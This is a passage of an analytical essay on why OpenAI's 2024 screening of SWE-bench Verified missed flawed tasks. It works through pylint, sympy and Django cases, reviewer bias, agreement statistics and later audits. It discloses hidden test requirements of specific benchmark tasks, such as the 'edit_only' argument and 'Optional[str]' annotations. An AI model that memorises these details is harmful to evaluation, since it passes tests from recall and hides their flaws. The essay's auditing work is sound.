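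A solver who guessed both names could still fail. For `a: str = None`, the tests require `get_annotation` to return `Optional[str]`, Python's notation for a value that is either text or `None`. Both `String`, which the user suggested, and `str`, copied from the hint, would fail. A careful developer might choose `Optional[str]` because `None` isn't text, but nothing in the issue requires it.

Two other test cases replace `get_annotation` with a stand-in and then call `infer_node`, so they depend on how the maintainers divided the work between those two internal functions. Only two of the 18 cases check the diagrams the user had asked about, and they compare whole files with stored copies.

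The discussion below the issue would have helped with some of this, but neither solvers nor annotators were allowed to use it. One commenter objected that the type hint in the user's example was incorrect, and another agreed. The message attached to the eventual solution explains that pyreverse now marks an attribute as optional based on its default value. But the discussion doesn't give the function names. When a volunteer asked for design guidance, the only advice was to start by reading the pyreverse code and a recent change to it.

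The issue text deserved a 0, or a 1 if the loose phrase "something like" counts against it. The tests were too narrow and deserved a 3, and certainly at least a 2. A 1 would mean that only unusual solutions fail, but here ordinary solutions would fail too.

An annotator could have noticed the problem just by reading one changed line in the test patch and looking for its function names in the short issue text. OpenAI had instructed annotators to make almost exactly this comparison.

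### sympy-18199: support for composite moduli

Sympy's function `nthroot_mod(a, n, p)` looks for whole numbers x such that xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by the modulus p. A user reported that the function missed a solution, and gave the example `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)`. Here 0 is a solution because 0⁵ and 17 × 17 both leave remainder 0 when divided by 17, but the function didn't return it.

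A developer can fix this with a short check at the start of the function, returning 0 if p divides a. Zero is the only solution for a prime modulus such as 17, because a prime that divides x⁵ must also divide x.

This correct solution fails because the tests also cover the PR's two other fixes. OpenAI doesn't reproduce those test lines, but the PR description it quotes includes the note "`nthroot_mod` now supports composite moduli". The word "now" implies that the function had not fully supported composite (non-prime) moduli before. Nothing in the issue text suggests that it should, since the user calls the modulus p, the usual letter for a prime, and the only example uses a prime.

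Supporting composite moduli takes much more work than adding the missing zero. For example, the numbers from 0 to 13 whose cube leaves remainder 1 when divided by 14 are 1, 9 and 11. A standard method for finding them splits 14 into its prime factors, 2 and 7, and solves the problem for each. The number must be odd, and it must leave remainder 1, 2 or 4 when divided by 7. The program then combines these conditions. If a prime appears more than once in the modulus, as in 8 = 2 × 2 × 2, the method needs a further step.

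The short fix also gives incomplete answers for composite moduli. With a modulus of 8, the cubes of 0, 2, 4 and 6 all leave remainder 0, but a function that returned only 0 would miss the other three. A developer who fixed just what the user described would therefore have no reason to write code that could pass tests for composite moduli.

The issue text is clear and deserved a 0, so the question about it could not have revealed this flaw. The tests deserved a 3 for being too broad. All three repairs concern the same function, but supporting a new class of moduli is a separate feature that a user who asked only for the missing zero would not expect.

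OpenAI's form also made the PR's other issues easy to overlook. It displayed one issue text and said that annotators could "usually find the original issue linked from the PR", but this PR linked to three issues. An annotator who read only the text on the form would not have had to work out which issue belonged to the task, a step that might have led them to notice the mismatch.

The ban on external links may have discouraged some annotators from opening the other two issues, but they didn't need to, because the PR description already mentioned composite moduli.

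### django-14725: an argument called `edit_only`

Django lets programmers group several web forms on one page in a formset. In a model formset, the forms correspond to database records, so a shop's staff could use one to edit the prices of ten products at once. In *Provide a way for model formsets to disallow new object creation*, Tim Graham asked for a way to let people edit existing records without creating new ones.

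Programmers had been trying to do this by setting `extra=0`, which removes the blank forms from the page. Graham explained that the setting was unreliable because a visitor could add forms with JavaScript or send additional data directly to the server. He didn't say how a programmer should turn on the new behaviour.

OpenAI reports that the tests require a new parameter, `edit_only`. Django's *Model Form Functions* lists it as a parameter of `modelformset_factory`, which builds model formsets. If the solver gives the parameter another name, any test that calls the function with `edit_only=True` fails with a TypeError. The 2023 filter did not search for this error.

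A developer could instead add an argument called `can_add` and make Django ignore new records when the argument is `False`. This would do everything Graham asked for but fail the tests.

`can_add` would be a natural name in Django, where `modelformset_factory` already had the arguments `can_delete`, `can_order` and `can_delete_extra`. Mathias Rav (2016) proposed a similar feature called `can_create`, although he noted that his version did not yet seem sufficient for model formsets. After the maintainers merged `edit_only`, the developer Matthias Kestenholz suggested on the Django ticket that `can_add=True` might be a better default than `edit_only=False` because it was more consistent with the rest of the code.

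The argument also has to be in the right place. Parth Patil had tried to add the feature two years earlier. That version, described in *GSoC Task 6* (2019), also named the parameter `edit_only` but put it in the class `BaseModelFormSet`.

The PR behind django-14725 built on Patil's work. According to the ticket history, a reviewer suggested adding the argument to `modelformset_factory`, and the contributor later added it to `inlineformset_factory` too, with tests for that function. The PR's first version would therefore almost certainly have failed the final version's tests, even though it used the right name.

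However, this case is less clear-cut than pylint-4551. Graham's text contains the phrase "edit only" in quotation marks, which becomes `edit_only` when written as a Python name. OpenAI says only that the issue text does not "explicitly" require the parameter. It also presents the task as an example of contamination, and does not say whether the audit classed its tests as narrow.

An annotator could have noticed the argument, decided that most developers would choose the same name, and given the tests a 1. But the evidence supports a 2, because following Django's existing names would also have been reasonable. The annotators could see those names in the code, but the ban on reading the discussion would have kept them from seeing Kestenholz's comment, which is direct evidence that another name made sense.

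GPT-5.2 solved the task partly by using information from outside it. In its reasoning, it wrote that an `edit_only` parameter was "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2" and that the code might predate it. Django did add the argument in version 4.1, according to its release notes. GPT-5.2 could have taken the name from Graham's phrase, but the issue text doesn't include the version in which Django later introduced it. OpenAI writes that the model correctly identified version 4.1, but the quoted reasoning gives both 4.1 and 4.2 as possibilities.

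OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, including this one. Those tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark, which is close to the six-point rise in the record score before the audit. Some of the solutions may not have come from memory, since a model can sometimes guess a name like `edit_only`. But when a model remembers a hidden requirement, the task counts as solved and its flaw becomes harder to notice.

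### What the annotators could see

Evidence of the flaw in pylint-4551 was in the test patch, and evidence of the flaw in sympy-18199 was on the PR page. OpenAI had told the annotators to read both sources, so they could have found the flaws without running code or reading a forbidden discussion. Lack of access therefore cannot fully explain why the screening missed these tasks.

In django-14725, the annotators could see the name `edit_only` in the PR, but they also had to judge whether a competent developer might have chosen a different name. This is harder than checking whether a function name appears in the issue text.

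These examples may not be typical of the 82 tasks flagged in the audit. OpenAI chose them to illustrate its findings, and a flaw it can explain in a few lines is probably easier to spot than most. The quotations also make the flaws look more obvious than they were in 2024. OpenAI's readers see the pylint import line on its own, with an explanation of the problem, while the annotators had to pick it out from the rest of the patch.

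## Reading tests without attempted solutions

The 2024 annotators could see the evidence they needed to find the flaws in pylint-4551 and sympy-18199. Two OpenAI employees have suggested why the annotators still missed such flaws. When the host of the Latent Space podcast suggested to one of them, Olivia Watkins, that OpenAI could have caught the problems in its original review, she replied that it is "definitely much harder to find a problem in the abstract" than when comparing the task with a very capable agent's best attempt.

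Earlier in the episode, the host remarked that OpenAI had unnecessarily tripled its costs by getting three reviews instead of one. Mia Glaese disagreed, because a reviewer has to understand the problem and the patch in the context of a whole codebase. She said three reviews were necessary and "maybe we should have done more".

OpenAI has not published how many of the six engineers in its 2026 audit objected to each task, but it could use those counts to check how much of the miss came from having fewer reviewers in 2024. If only one of the six typically objected to a flagged task, three similar reviewers would all miss the flaw more than half the time, so bad luck in 2024 would be a good explanation. If five typically objected, three similar reviewers would all miss it only about once in 216 times. The 2024 annotators flagged the tests of about 1,038 tasks, so at that rate they should have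 missed only about five more, but the audit flagged 82. That would mean the engineers saw or looked for something the annotators didn't.

### What a failed attempt adds

A reader can see that a test is too narrow only by thinking of a correct solution that would fail it. Aggarwal and Hu give an example from SWE-bench Verified, django-16667. Django's `SelectDateWidget`, a form element for choosing a date, crashed when a request contained a very large year, month or day. The issue text calls for the crash to be fixed but doesn't specify what the widget should return instead, and the test accepts only `"0-0-0"`.

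An annotator who reads this test beside the gold patch sees code that returns `"0-0-0"` and a test that checks for it. To see the problem, the annotator has to ask what else a developer might return. The widget already returns the submitted values for other invalid dates, and a fix that did the same here would stop the crash but fail the test.

A reviewer who can see a failed fix only has to decide whether it is reasonable, which is much easier than inventing it.

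Failed attempts can also expose wide tests. In OpenAI's runs of sympy-18199, models often made the fix the issue described but still failed. A reviewer who sees such a patch fail has an obvious reason to check what the tests cover.

A failed patch may just be wrong, and Aggarwal and Hu warn that it "proves nothing on its own". How it fails is more informative. They looked at failed patches from the 30 best public submissions to SWE-bench Verified. On tasks whose tests their two AI judges flagged as too strict, 90% of those patches failed only the tests for the fix and broke nothing else, compared with 51% on tasks that neither judge flagged.

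An attempt is also less useful if the solver remembers the maintainers' solution. A model that reproduces the gold patch passes the tests and gives the reviewer no alternative to consider.

Researchers have measured how much seeing attempted solutions helps AI reviewers, but not human ones. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used language models to look for faults in two scientific benchmarks. In one benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 found 10 of the 12 known faults without an attempt, and 11 when it was also given an agent's program, its result and the grading log. Results on the other benchmark varied between models. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) also reports that its AI auditor finds more problems when it can read records of agents' runs.

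A reader can find many narrow tests without seeing any attempted solutions. Aggarwal and Hu's judges saw only the issue text and the tests, and still flagged nearly all the tests that the 2024 annotators had unanimously objected to. However, unlike the annotators using OpenAI's 2024 form, the judges had to list what the tests require and, for each requirement that the issue leaves open, describe a reasonable fix that would violate it or explain why none would.

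Aggarwal and Hu also tried a one-paragraph prompt without these steps, and the share of known strict tests that both judges flagged fell from 81% to 72%. Asking for a counterexample may therefore help, but the short prompt also left out definitions and examples, which could explain some of the drop.

### When failures became useful evidence

In 2024, failed attempts would have been a poor guide to which tasks were unfair, because agents failed most tasks. OpenAI reported that the best agents solved only 20% of the original SWE-bench that August, and GPT-4o solved 16%.

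Given GPT-4o's estimated success rates on the kept and removed tasks, a single failure was weak evidence that the annotators had removed a task. For a task picked at random, learning that GPT-4o had failed it would raise the chance that the annotators had removed it only from 68% to about 75%.

Failures by stronger models were more informative about flaws in the tasks. GPT-4o failed about 334 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, so the 82 tasks that OpenAI later flagged made up at most about a quarter of its failures. Those 82 tasks made up 59.4% of the 138 that o3 did not consistently solve.

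Failed agent runs in 2024 did, however, help OpenAI discover the kind of flaw that it later asked annotators to find by reading. Watkins told Latent Space that OpenAI's staff began to suspect SWE-bench when they realised that agents sometimes failed because a problem was badly set up, not because they lacked ability.

Some of those runs might also have helped the annotators, because even a less capable model can give a function a different but sensible name. But someone would have had to sort the useful failures from a much larger number of bad patches, for up to 1,699 tasks.

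Watkins's explanation may not fully apply to the 2026 audit, because she believed, but wasn't certain, that the reviewers could see models' solutions. If they couldn't, o3's failures helped OpenAI choose which tasks to examine but didn't help the reviewers find the flaws in them. Glaese's description of the audit as "a deeper dive" than the original work doesn't settle whether the reviewers could see the solutions.

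### Did the gold patch make its own choices look natural?

The annotators may also have found it harder to imagine other solutions because they had already seen the maintainers' answer. People who know a solution can find it difficult to judge what someone without it would think of, a problem known as the curse of knowledge. Tu and colleagues suggest that this is why benchmark creators leave out requirements that seem obvious to them. The 2024 annotators had not written the solutions, but OpenAI asked them to study the PR before reading the issue.

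OpenAI reminded annotators in its instructions that the tests "were written with a particular solution in mind" and might not suit other valid solutions. It did not warn them that seeing the solution could affect their judgement.

Seeing the gold patch can also help a reviewer identify which functions and messages are new. A reviewer who saw only the tests for pylint-4551 might assume that `get_annotation` already existed.

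Aggarwal and Hu tested both possibilities with their AI judges. They normally withheld the gold patch, partly to avoid anchoring the judges, or making them rely too heavily on the information they see first. The experiment used 138 tasks, 75 with tests known to be too strict and 63 with tests that appeared fair. They ran the normal prompt twice to measure random variation, then ran it with the gold patch included. A task counted as flagged only if both judges flagged it.

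| | Gold patch withheld | Same prompt, second run | Gold patch shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict tests flagged, out of 75 | 61 | 60 | 65 |
| Fair tests flagged, out of 63 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Flags changed from the first run | | 6 | 5 |
| Agreement between the judges (kappa) | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| Tasks with widely differing scores | 10 | 12 | 5 |

Showing the gold patch changed about as many flags as rerunning the prompt did, so Aggarwal and Hu concluded that it made no measurable difference to accuracy. All five changes added a flag, four on strict tests and one on a fair test, whereas a gold patch that hid flaws should have removed some. If each change were equally likely to add or remove a flag, all five would go the same way one time in 16, so this is only weak evidence that the gold patch helped.

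The clearest effect was on agreement between the judges. Kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, rose to 0.87. This suggests that the gold patch brought the judges' opinions closer together. If it did the same to the 2024 annotators, their three reviews were less independent than they appeared, although agreement alone does not mean they were wrong.

This experiment can't settle whether seeing the gold patch keeps people from noticing flaws in the tests, for several reasons, the most important being the choice of tasks. Of the 75 strict tests, 45 came from tasks that OpenAI had excluded in 2024 because all three annotators objected to the tests. Those annotators had seen the gold patch and noticed the flaw anyway. If seeing the patch does keep people from noticing certain flaws, the tasks where that happened would not be among those 45.

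The judges may also have known some of the solutions already, even when the patch was withheld. OpenAI found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the gold patch or exact details of the task description for some SWE-bench Verified tasks. Those were older models, but the judges may have seen similar material in training.

The prompt may also have protected the judges from anchoring. The judges were told to picture developers who had seen neither the tests nor the original fix, and to work through possible alternatives. The 2024 annotators received a general warning but no such procedure.

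### Experiments on code reviewers

None of the experiments on human reviewers described here tested whether seeing a correct solution makes reviewers less likely to notice that a test is too narrow, but related studies make the idea plausible.

Research on design fixation comes closest to the annotators' situation. *Requirements Framing Affects Design Creativity*, a 2019 paper that reviews this research, reports that designers who see an example tend to produce very similar solutions, and that common examples have a stronger effect than unusual ones. A gold patch is often an ordinary, sensible fix, so it could make other ordinary fixes harder to think of. However, these experiments measured what people designed, while the annotators had to judge whether other designs should pass.

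Irrelevant information can also influence judgements of code. *Anchoring Code Understandability Evaluations Through Task Descriptions* (Wyrich et al., 2022) describes an experiment in which participants rated how easy three pieces of code were to understand. Beside the code, they saw a score from a made-up measure. Different scores shifted their ratings by about 1.3 standard deviations, a large effect. Unlike the made-up score, however, a gold patch contains real information that reviewers have good reason to use.

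In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) studied 29 developers who looked for problems in small programs. Some started from a ChatGPT review, which on average identified 42% of the problems the researchers had planted. These developers concentrated on the places ChatGPT had mentioned and found a median of 50% of the planted problems, the same as developers who worked without help. The researchers suggested showing the AI review only after people had submitted their own comments.

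That result also complicates Watkins's explanation. A failed attempt can help a reviewer notice the requirement the model missed, but it may also lead the reviewer to overlook other hidden requirements in the same test.

The order in which reviewers see the material may matter too. *Test-Driven Code Review* (Spadini, Palomba and colleagues, 2019) had 92 developers review code and tests that both contained planted errors. Developers who saw the tests before the main code found 40% of the errors in the tests, compared with 17% for those who saw the main code first. But the tests-first group found fewer maintainability problems in the main code. On the 2024 form, OpenAI placed the gold patch above the test patch, and annotators had already opened the PR.

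The difference is large, but Spadini and colleagues planted mistakes such as wrong boundary checks, whereas a narrow test is usually correct for the solution it accompanies. A reviewer can study such a test closely and still see nothing wrong. The result supports the claim that the order affects how carefully people read tests more than the claim that the gold patch biases their judgement.

There has been little direct research on hindsight. *Cognitive Biases in Software Engineering*, a 2017 literature survey, found only six studies in the category that includes it. The survey also reports evidence that experts are less prone to anchoring than novices. The 2024 annotators fall somewhere in between, because they were experienced programmers but often new to the project whose tests they were judging.

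### Reviewers who expected to find flaws

The difference between the two reviews may be due as much to the 2026 engineers as to the 2024 annotators. If the engineers knew that o3 had trouble with every task they reviewed, they had reason to expect flaws.

Using more reviewers would have amplified any resulting tendency to object to fair tasks. If each reviewer independently has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting to a fair task, the chance that at least one objects is 27% with three reviewers and 47% with six. The team that rechecked the flags could have removed these mistakes, but it too was looking at tasks that someone had already called flawed.

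Suspicion can also help reviewers find real problems. *Primers or Reminders?* reports an experiment where developers reviewed code with another reviewer's comment visible. When the comment pointed out a type of bug that reviewers do not normally consider, the developers were more likely to find another bug of that type and no less likely to find other types. The 2026 engineers may have benefited in the same way if they were expecting hidden requirements. But OpenAI had warned the 2024 annotators about unstated names and error messages, so a reminder alone was not enough to keep them from missing the flaws.

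There is good evidence that unfair tests are concentrated among the tasks that models fail. Aggarwal and Hu did not tell their judges how agents had performed, yet the judges flagged 85% of the tasks that none of the top 30 submissions solved and only 5% of those that at least 90% of the submissions solved. Harder tasks received more flags, but at every level of difficulty agents solved flagged tasks far less often than unflagged ones.

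Suspicion therefore can't be the main reason OpenAI found many flaws in the tasks o3 failed. It could still have made OpenAI's 59.4% figure somewhat too high, especially by leading reviewers to count borderline tasks as flawed.

### An experiment that could separate the causes

Researchers could separate these explanations by giving comparable groups of developers the same tasks and changing one condition at a time. Some tasks should have unfair tests and others fair tests, including some fairly tested tasks that strong models fail. Otherwise, a group that flags everything would appear to do best.

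| Change for one group | Result that would support the explanation |
|---|---|
| Show a sensible failed attempt | The group finds more unfair tests without flagging many more fair ones |
| Hide the gold patch until after the first judgement | The group finds more unfair tests |
| Say that strong models fail the task, but show no attempt | The group flags more tasks, including fair ones |
| Use six reviewers instead of three | More unfair tests receive a flag, often from only one or two people |

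Nobody appears to have published such an experiment with human reviewers. OpenAI's July 2026 audit of SWE-bench Pro came closest, because its engineers formed a judgement before they consulted any automated analysis or model's attempt. If OpenAI recorded their judgements both before and after they saw this material, it could count how often they changed their minds.

It published only the final results. Those engineers also saw the gold patch from the start, and an automated filter had already flagged every task they reviewed. OpenAI reports that "not broken" was not the most common human verdict on any flagged task. The filter may have been accurate, or the engineers may have trusted it too much, but we can't tell without a group of unflagged tasks for comparison.

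## Reviewer disagreement, the severity cut-off and the choice of 500 tasks

A task could stay in SWE-bench Verified even if an annotator noticed a hidden requirement in 2024. The annotator also had to rate how serious the problem was, and OpenAI kept tasks whose labels were all 0 or 1.

### "Unusual" and "perfectly reasonable" solutions

For tests, OpenAI's cut-off between a 1 and a 2 depended on whether the correct solutions they might reject were "unusual" or "perfectly reasonable", but a solution can be both. Suppose nine in ten developers would name Django's new argument `edit_only` and one in ten would name it `can_add`. A test that requires `edit_only` would accept most correct solutions but reject a reasonable one, so either score would fit.

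Annotators also had to guess how common a solution would be. In django-11790, the username field on Django's login form had lost its `maxlength` attribute, which limits how many characters a user can type. The test checks that Django stores the limit as the integer 255. A solution that stores the text `'255'` produces the same web page but fails the test.

An annotator might easily have called that solution unusual, but Django's own `CharField` stores the limit as text. Aggarwal and Hu loosened the test to check the web page instead and regraded 23 failed patches from leading AI systems, and all but one passed. The original test had rejected most of these systems' fixes, which is hard to reconcile with a label of 1.

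Aggarwal and Hu used a stricter cut-off for their AI judges, which had to flag a test if they could describe a reasonable correct fix that would fail it, even if most developers would probably make the choice the test required. Some of the tasks the judges flagged may therefore have warranted a 1 under OpenAI's rules, in which case the annotators who passed them followed their instructions.

This difference shows up in four tasks that the judges flagged even though the 2024 annotators and nearly all the leading AI systems had no trouble with them. The tests required details such as a particular list order or an exact error message. Whether such a test is unfair depends on how serious one considers it to reject a correct solution that hardly anyone writes.

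OpenAI's announcement does not say how many of the 500 tasks have a test label of 1. Anyone could count them in the annotation file it published, but none of the studies discussed here reports the number. Aggarwal and Hu's work suggests an upper limit. They selected 157 tasks from SWE-bench Verified using several conditions, one of which was that all three annotators had found no problem with the tests. Every task in SWE-bench Verified had received only 0s and 1s, so this condition would exclude nothing unless "no problem" meant a 0. If it did, at most 343 of the 500 tasks have a 1 from any annotator, and the true number could be much lower.

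The count would help show whether a stricter cut-off could have prevented the miss. OpenAI chose a four-point scale because it captured more detail than a yes-or-no answer, but its filter then reduced the scale to yes or no. Removing every task with a 1 would have caught the hidden requirements that annotators noticed and considered minor, but not the ones they overlooked.

A stricter rule would also have made it harder to find 500 tasks. Only about 539 passed the original filter, so if more than 39 of them had a severity score of 1, fewer than 500 would have been left. OpenAI could have made up part of the loss by screening the other 595 tasks in SWE-bench. At the original pass rate, about 189 of those would have passed, though some would also have had a 1.

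### How often the annotators disagreed

Oliva and colleagues measured agreement in OpenAI's data with Krippendorff's alpha, a standard statistic for comparing people who label the same items:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

The observed disagreement is how often two labels on the same task differ. The expected disagreement is how often they would differ if someone shuffled all the labels randomly among the tasks. Alpha is 1 if the annotators always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than they would by chance. Oliva and colleagues treat values below 0.66 as poor and values of at least 0.80 as substantial.

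They first converted each label to a pass (0 or 1) or a fail (2 or 3), so a disagreement between a 0 and a 1 did not count. Alpha was 0.41 for the tests. For the issue text, they report 0.24 in one place and 0.21 in another. All three figures are well inside the poor range.

The figures in *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* make it possible to work out how the annotators' verdicts were distributed:

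| Verdicts of the three annotators | Issue text | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| All three passed the task | 1,049 | 660 |
| Annotators split | 589 | 718 |
| All three failed the task | 61 | 321 |

When three annotators split, two of the three possible pairs disagree, so the 718 split verdicts on tests mean that 28.2% of all pairs disagreed. An alpha of 0.41 implies that randomly shuffled labels would disagree in about 47.7% of pairs. The annotators disagreed less often than that, but still more than half as often as shuffled labels would have.

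Alpha is lower for the issue text than for the tests, even though fewer pairs of annotators disagreed about it (23.1%). Annotators failed so few issue texts that even shuffled labels would usually have matched, so matching labels do little to raise alpha. However, all three annotators objected to the issue text in only 61 (9%) of the 650 tasks where at least one did, compared with 31% for the tests.

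This disagreement shows that when one annotator considered a problem serious, the other two often missed it or thought it minor, which makes three approvals less reassuring. It did not directly put flawed tasks into SWE-bench Verified, because one objection was enough to remove a task.

The alpha of 0.41 and the verdict counts together imply that exactly one annotator objected to the tests in about 390 tasks. Because the published alpha is rounded, the number could be from about 340 to 440. Some of these lone objections were probably mistaken. Where the objection was right, the flaw was caught only because that annotator happened to be assigned the task.

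OpenAI handled disagreement differently in its July 2026 audit of SWE-bench Pro. It reports that engineers escalated cases where they disagreed or had low confidence. This can prevent a good task from being rejected because of one person's mistaken objection, but it cannot help when nobody notices a flaw, because there is no disagreement to escalate.

### Another team tries the same rubric

Oliva and colleagues also found low agreement when they applied OpenAI's rubric to 840 tasks from SWE-Gym, a similar dataset drawn from other projects. Their seven annotators were software engineering researchers, each with at least three years of professional development experience. This suggests that the low agreement in OpenAI's review was not simply the fault of its annotators.

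They prepared by studying OpenAI's published labels and explanations for a week, meeting daily to settle unclear cases. An AI model wrote them summaries of each project's structure and tests. Two people then labelled each task, and the team met at least once a week to discuss disagreements.

The team worked for seven weeks and about 882 hours without reaching acceptable agreement in any week. Weekly alpha ranged from 0.24 to 0.46 for the issue text, and from 0.39 down to −0.012, slightly worse than chance, for the tests. Oliva and colleagues concluded that what makes a test adequate is "inherently subjective and difficult to standardize".

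Familiarity with the code also seems to have affected agreement. The team agreed most about tests in the first week, when many of the tasks came from a project its members had already discussed in depth. They agreed least in the week they worked on SQLGlot, when they did not know the project well enough to judge its tests. Many of OpenAI's annotators were also new to the projects they worked on.

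The replication has weaknesses. The researchers worked to tight deadlines and acknowledge that they could not fully follow the usual methodological standards. They also later built an automated alternative to human labelling, which gave them a reason to emphasise how hard the manual work was. But a different, well-prepared team still got results close to OpenAI's, which suggests that much of the disagreement came from the questions and the material.

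Elsewhere, Oliva and colleagues acknowledge that the line between a 1 and a 2 can be "inherently challenging" to draw. Their own results make it hard to believe their claim that OpenAI's careful work on the rubric minimises this problem.

People agree much more when the question is narrower. The two researchers who cleaned the labels for *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* looked for specific mistakes, such as unstated error messages, and agreed with a kappa of 0.928. Kappa is a different statistic from alpha, and two co-authors working closely together tend to agree, so the numbers are not directly comparable. Still, checking whether a message appears in a text is easier than deciding whether a solution is unusual.

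AI judges also disagreed, even with a detailed prompt. Aggarwal and Hu report a kappa of 0.82 between their two judges in the final trial, which used tasks chosen because the answer was clear. Across all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, kappa fell to 0.61. The two judges' scores differed by at least two points on a four-point scale for 57 of these tasks.

The rule for combining opinions has a large effect on the number of flagged tasks. Aggarwal and Hu required both judges to agree, and so flagged 117 tasks, or 23% of the benchmark. Exactly one judge flagged another 87, so OpenAI's rule that any objection counts would have flagged 204 tasks, or 41%. That figure would include many false alarms, because one of the judges, when used alone, flagged 18% of the fair tests in the final trial.

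### How many flaws three reviewers miss

A simple calculation shows how accurate the 2024 annotators would have had to be to produce the results OpenAI found. It is only an illustration, because nobody knows how many of the annotators' objections were correct.

If each annotator independently notices a given flaw with probability p, all three miss it with probability (1 − p)³. The 2026 audit found flaws in at least 16.4% of SWE-bench Verified. The same share of the 539 tasks that passed the filter would be about 88 tasks. The annotators had flagged the tests in 1,038 tasks.

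If all those flags were right, there were 1,126 flawed tasks and the annotators missed 88 of them, or 7.8%, which gives p = 57%. If only half the flags were right, they missed 88 of 607, or 14.5%, and p = 47%. Either way, annotators who each noticed about half of all flaws would have produced this result. Since 88 is a minimum, the real p may have been lower.

So the screening could remove most flawed tasks and still leave dozens behind, even if no one was especially careless. The calculation assumes that all flaws are equally easy to notice, but some must have been much easier to notice than others. With p = 57%, all three annotators should have objected to the tests in about 211 tasks, and they actually did so in 321.

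This matters because three reviewers will catch nearly all the obvious flaws, so the ones that remain are mostly subtle. Suppose that half of all flaws are obvious, with a 90% chance that any one reviewer notices them, and half are subtle, with a 30% chance. The average reviewer still catches 60% of flaws, but a group of reviewers misses far more than it would if every flaw had a 60% chance of being noticed:

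| Share of flaws that every reviewer misses | Three reviewers | Six reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| All flaws equally visible (p = 0.6) | 6.4% | 0.4% |
| Obvious flaws (p = 0.9) | 0.1% | under 0.01% |
| Subtle flaws (p = 0.3) | 34.3% | 11.8% |
| Half obvious, half subtle | 17.2% | 5.9% |

In the mixed case, three reviewers miss 17% of the flaws, and nearly all of those are subtle. If half of the 1,038 test flags were right, this would leave about 108 flawed tasks among the 539, or about 100 in the final 500. That is somewhat more than the 82 that OpenAI's audit found after examining only 138 tasks. But the probabilities are invented, so this rough match doesn't confirm them.

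The mixed case also suggests that the 2026 engineers could have found more flaws without being better reviewers. Six new reviewers, each with the same 30% chance of noticing a subtle flaw, would together find 88% of the subtle flaws that the first three missed. They would still miss some, so a few of the 56 audited tasks without a confirmed flaw may have one.

"Subtle" here means only that few reviewers notice the flaw. It may still be simple to explain, like the one in pylint-4551.

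Extra reviews would have cost less if OpenAI had limited them to the tasks that passed the screening. Oliva and colleagues estimate that the 2024 annotation took 2,265 hours and cost more than $170,000. That is exactly 80 minutes per task, or about 27 minutes per review, so the estimate appears to be based on an assumed average rather than OpenAI's records. At that rate, three more reviews of each of the 539 remaining tasks would have taken about 720 hours, adding just under a third to the total. In the mixed case, they would have reduced the share of missed flaws from 17% to 6%.

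They would also have removed more good tasks by mistake, and OpenAI had only 39 tasks to spare.

### The preference for long tasks

When it picked the final 500, OpenAI gave preference to tasks expected to take more than an hour. This could have brought in extra flaws, because long tasks are much more likely to have unfair tests. Aggarwal and Hu break down their judges' flags by the annotators' time estimates, and also give the share of the 30 best public submissions that solved the average task in each group:

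| Estimated time to solve | Tasks | Flagged by both judges | Solved, if flagged | Solved, if not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 194 | 26 (13%) | 41% | 93% |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 261 | 65 (25%) | 32% | 85% |
| Over 1 hour | 45 | 26 (58%) | 16% | 68% |

The judges flagged long tasks more than four times as often as the shortest ones. But only 45 of the 500 tasks are long, and they account for just 26 of the 117 flags. The other 91 flags are on the 455 tasks that should take less than an hour, so the judges would still have flagged 20% of the benchmark if OpenAI had left out every long task.

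OpenAI's preference for long tasks had an even smaller effect than those 26 flags suggest, because a random selection would have included most of the same tasks. If the 45 long tasks were the only long ones to survive the filter, as OpenAI's description implies, a random draw of 500 from the 539 would have included about 42 of them. The preference therefore replaced about three shorter tasks with long ones, adding at most one or two flagged tasks.

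The rate is likely high among long tasks partly because larger changes give tests more details to depend on. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* compares tasks whose tests all three annotators rejected with tasks whose tests all three accepted, after removing suspected labelling errors. The gold patches averaged 78 changed lines in the rejected group and 14 in the accepted group, but the issue texts were almost the same length, at 196 and 187 words. The rejected tasks therefore left many more decisions for the solver to guess.

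The annotators don't seem to have been less careful with long tasks. The filter removed 88% of the long tasks, compared with 63% of the shorter ones. If every removed task was flawed and the AI judges were right about the rest, the annotators missed about 7% of the flawed long tasks and 11% of the flawed shorter ones. If only half the removals were justified, they missed about 14% and 19%. So many long tasks were flawed to begin with that even fairly thorough screening left a high proportion of flawed tasks among the few that remained.

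## How many flawed tasks other reviews found

OpenAI has not published the list of tasks it flagged, so the best check on its audit is what other reviews found in the same benchmark. In June 2025, Brand and Denain estimated for Epoch AI that 5% to 10% of SWE-bench Verified was flawed. *PAIChecker* (Wang, Xu and He, 2026) compared the pull request with the issue for all 500 tasks and found a mismatch in 13.6%. Aggarwal and Hu used two AI judges, which flagged 23% of tasks.

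| Review | Method | What counted as a flaw | Tasks | Share of all 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brand and Denain | Read 40 of the 85 tasks that five leading submissions all failed, then extrapolated | Unclear issue text or overly restrictive tests | 14 found, 25 to 50 estimated | 5% to 10% |
| OpenAI | At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that o3 did not consistently solve | Material issues in the tests or the description | 82 | At least 16.4% |
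| Wang and colleagues | Read the issue, PR and discussions for all 500 tasks | PR and issue do not match | 68 | 13.6% |
| Aggarwal and Hu | Two AI judges read the issue text and tests for all 500 tasks | Some reasonable correct fix would fail the tests | 117 | 23.4% |

These figures should not be averaged, because the reviewers looked at different tasks and counted different things. In *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair*, Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) declined to pool results from 33 studies for the same reason.

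### The 2025 estimate of 5 to 10%

Brand and Denain judged 14 of the 40 tasks they read (35%) to be invalid. Applying that rate to the tasks that all five submissions had failed gave an error rate of about 6% for the benchmark. Including tasks that only one or two of the submissions had solved raised the figure to 10%.

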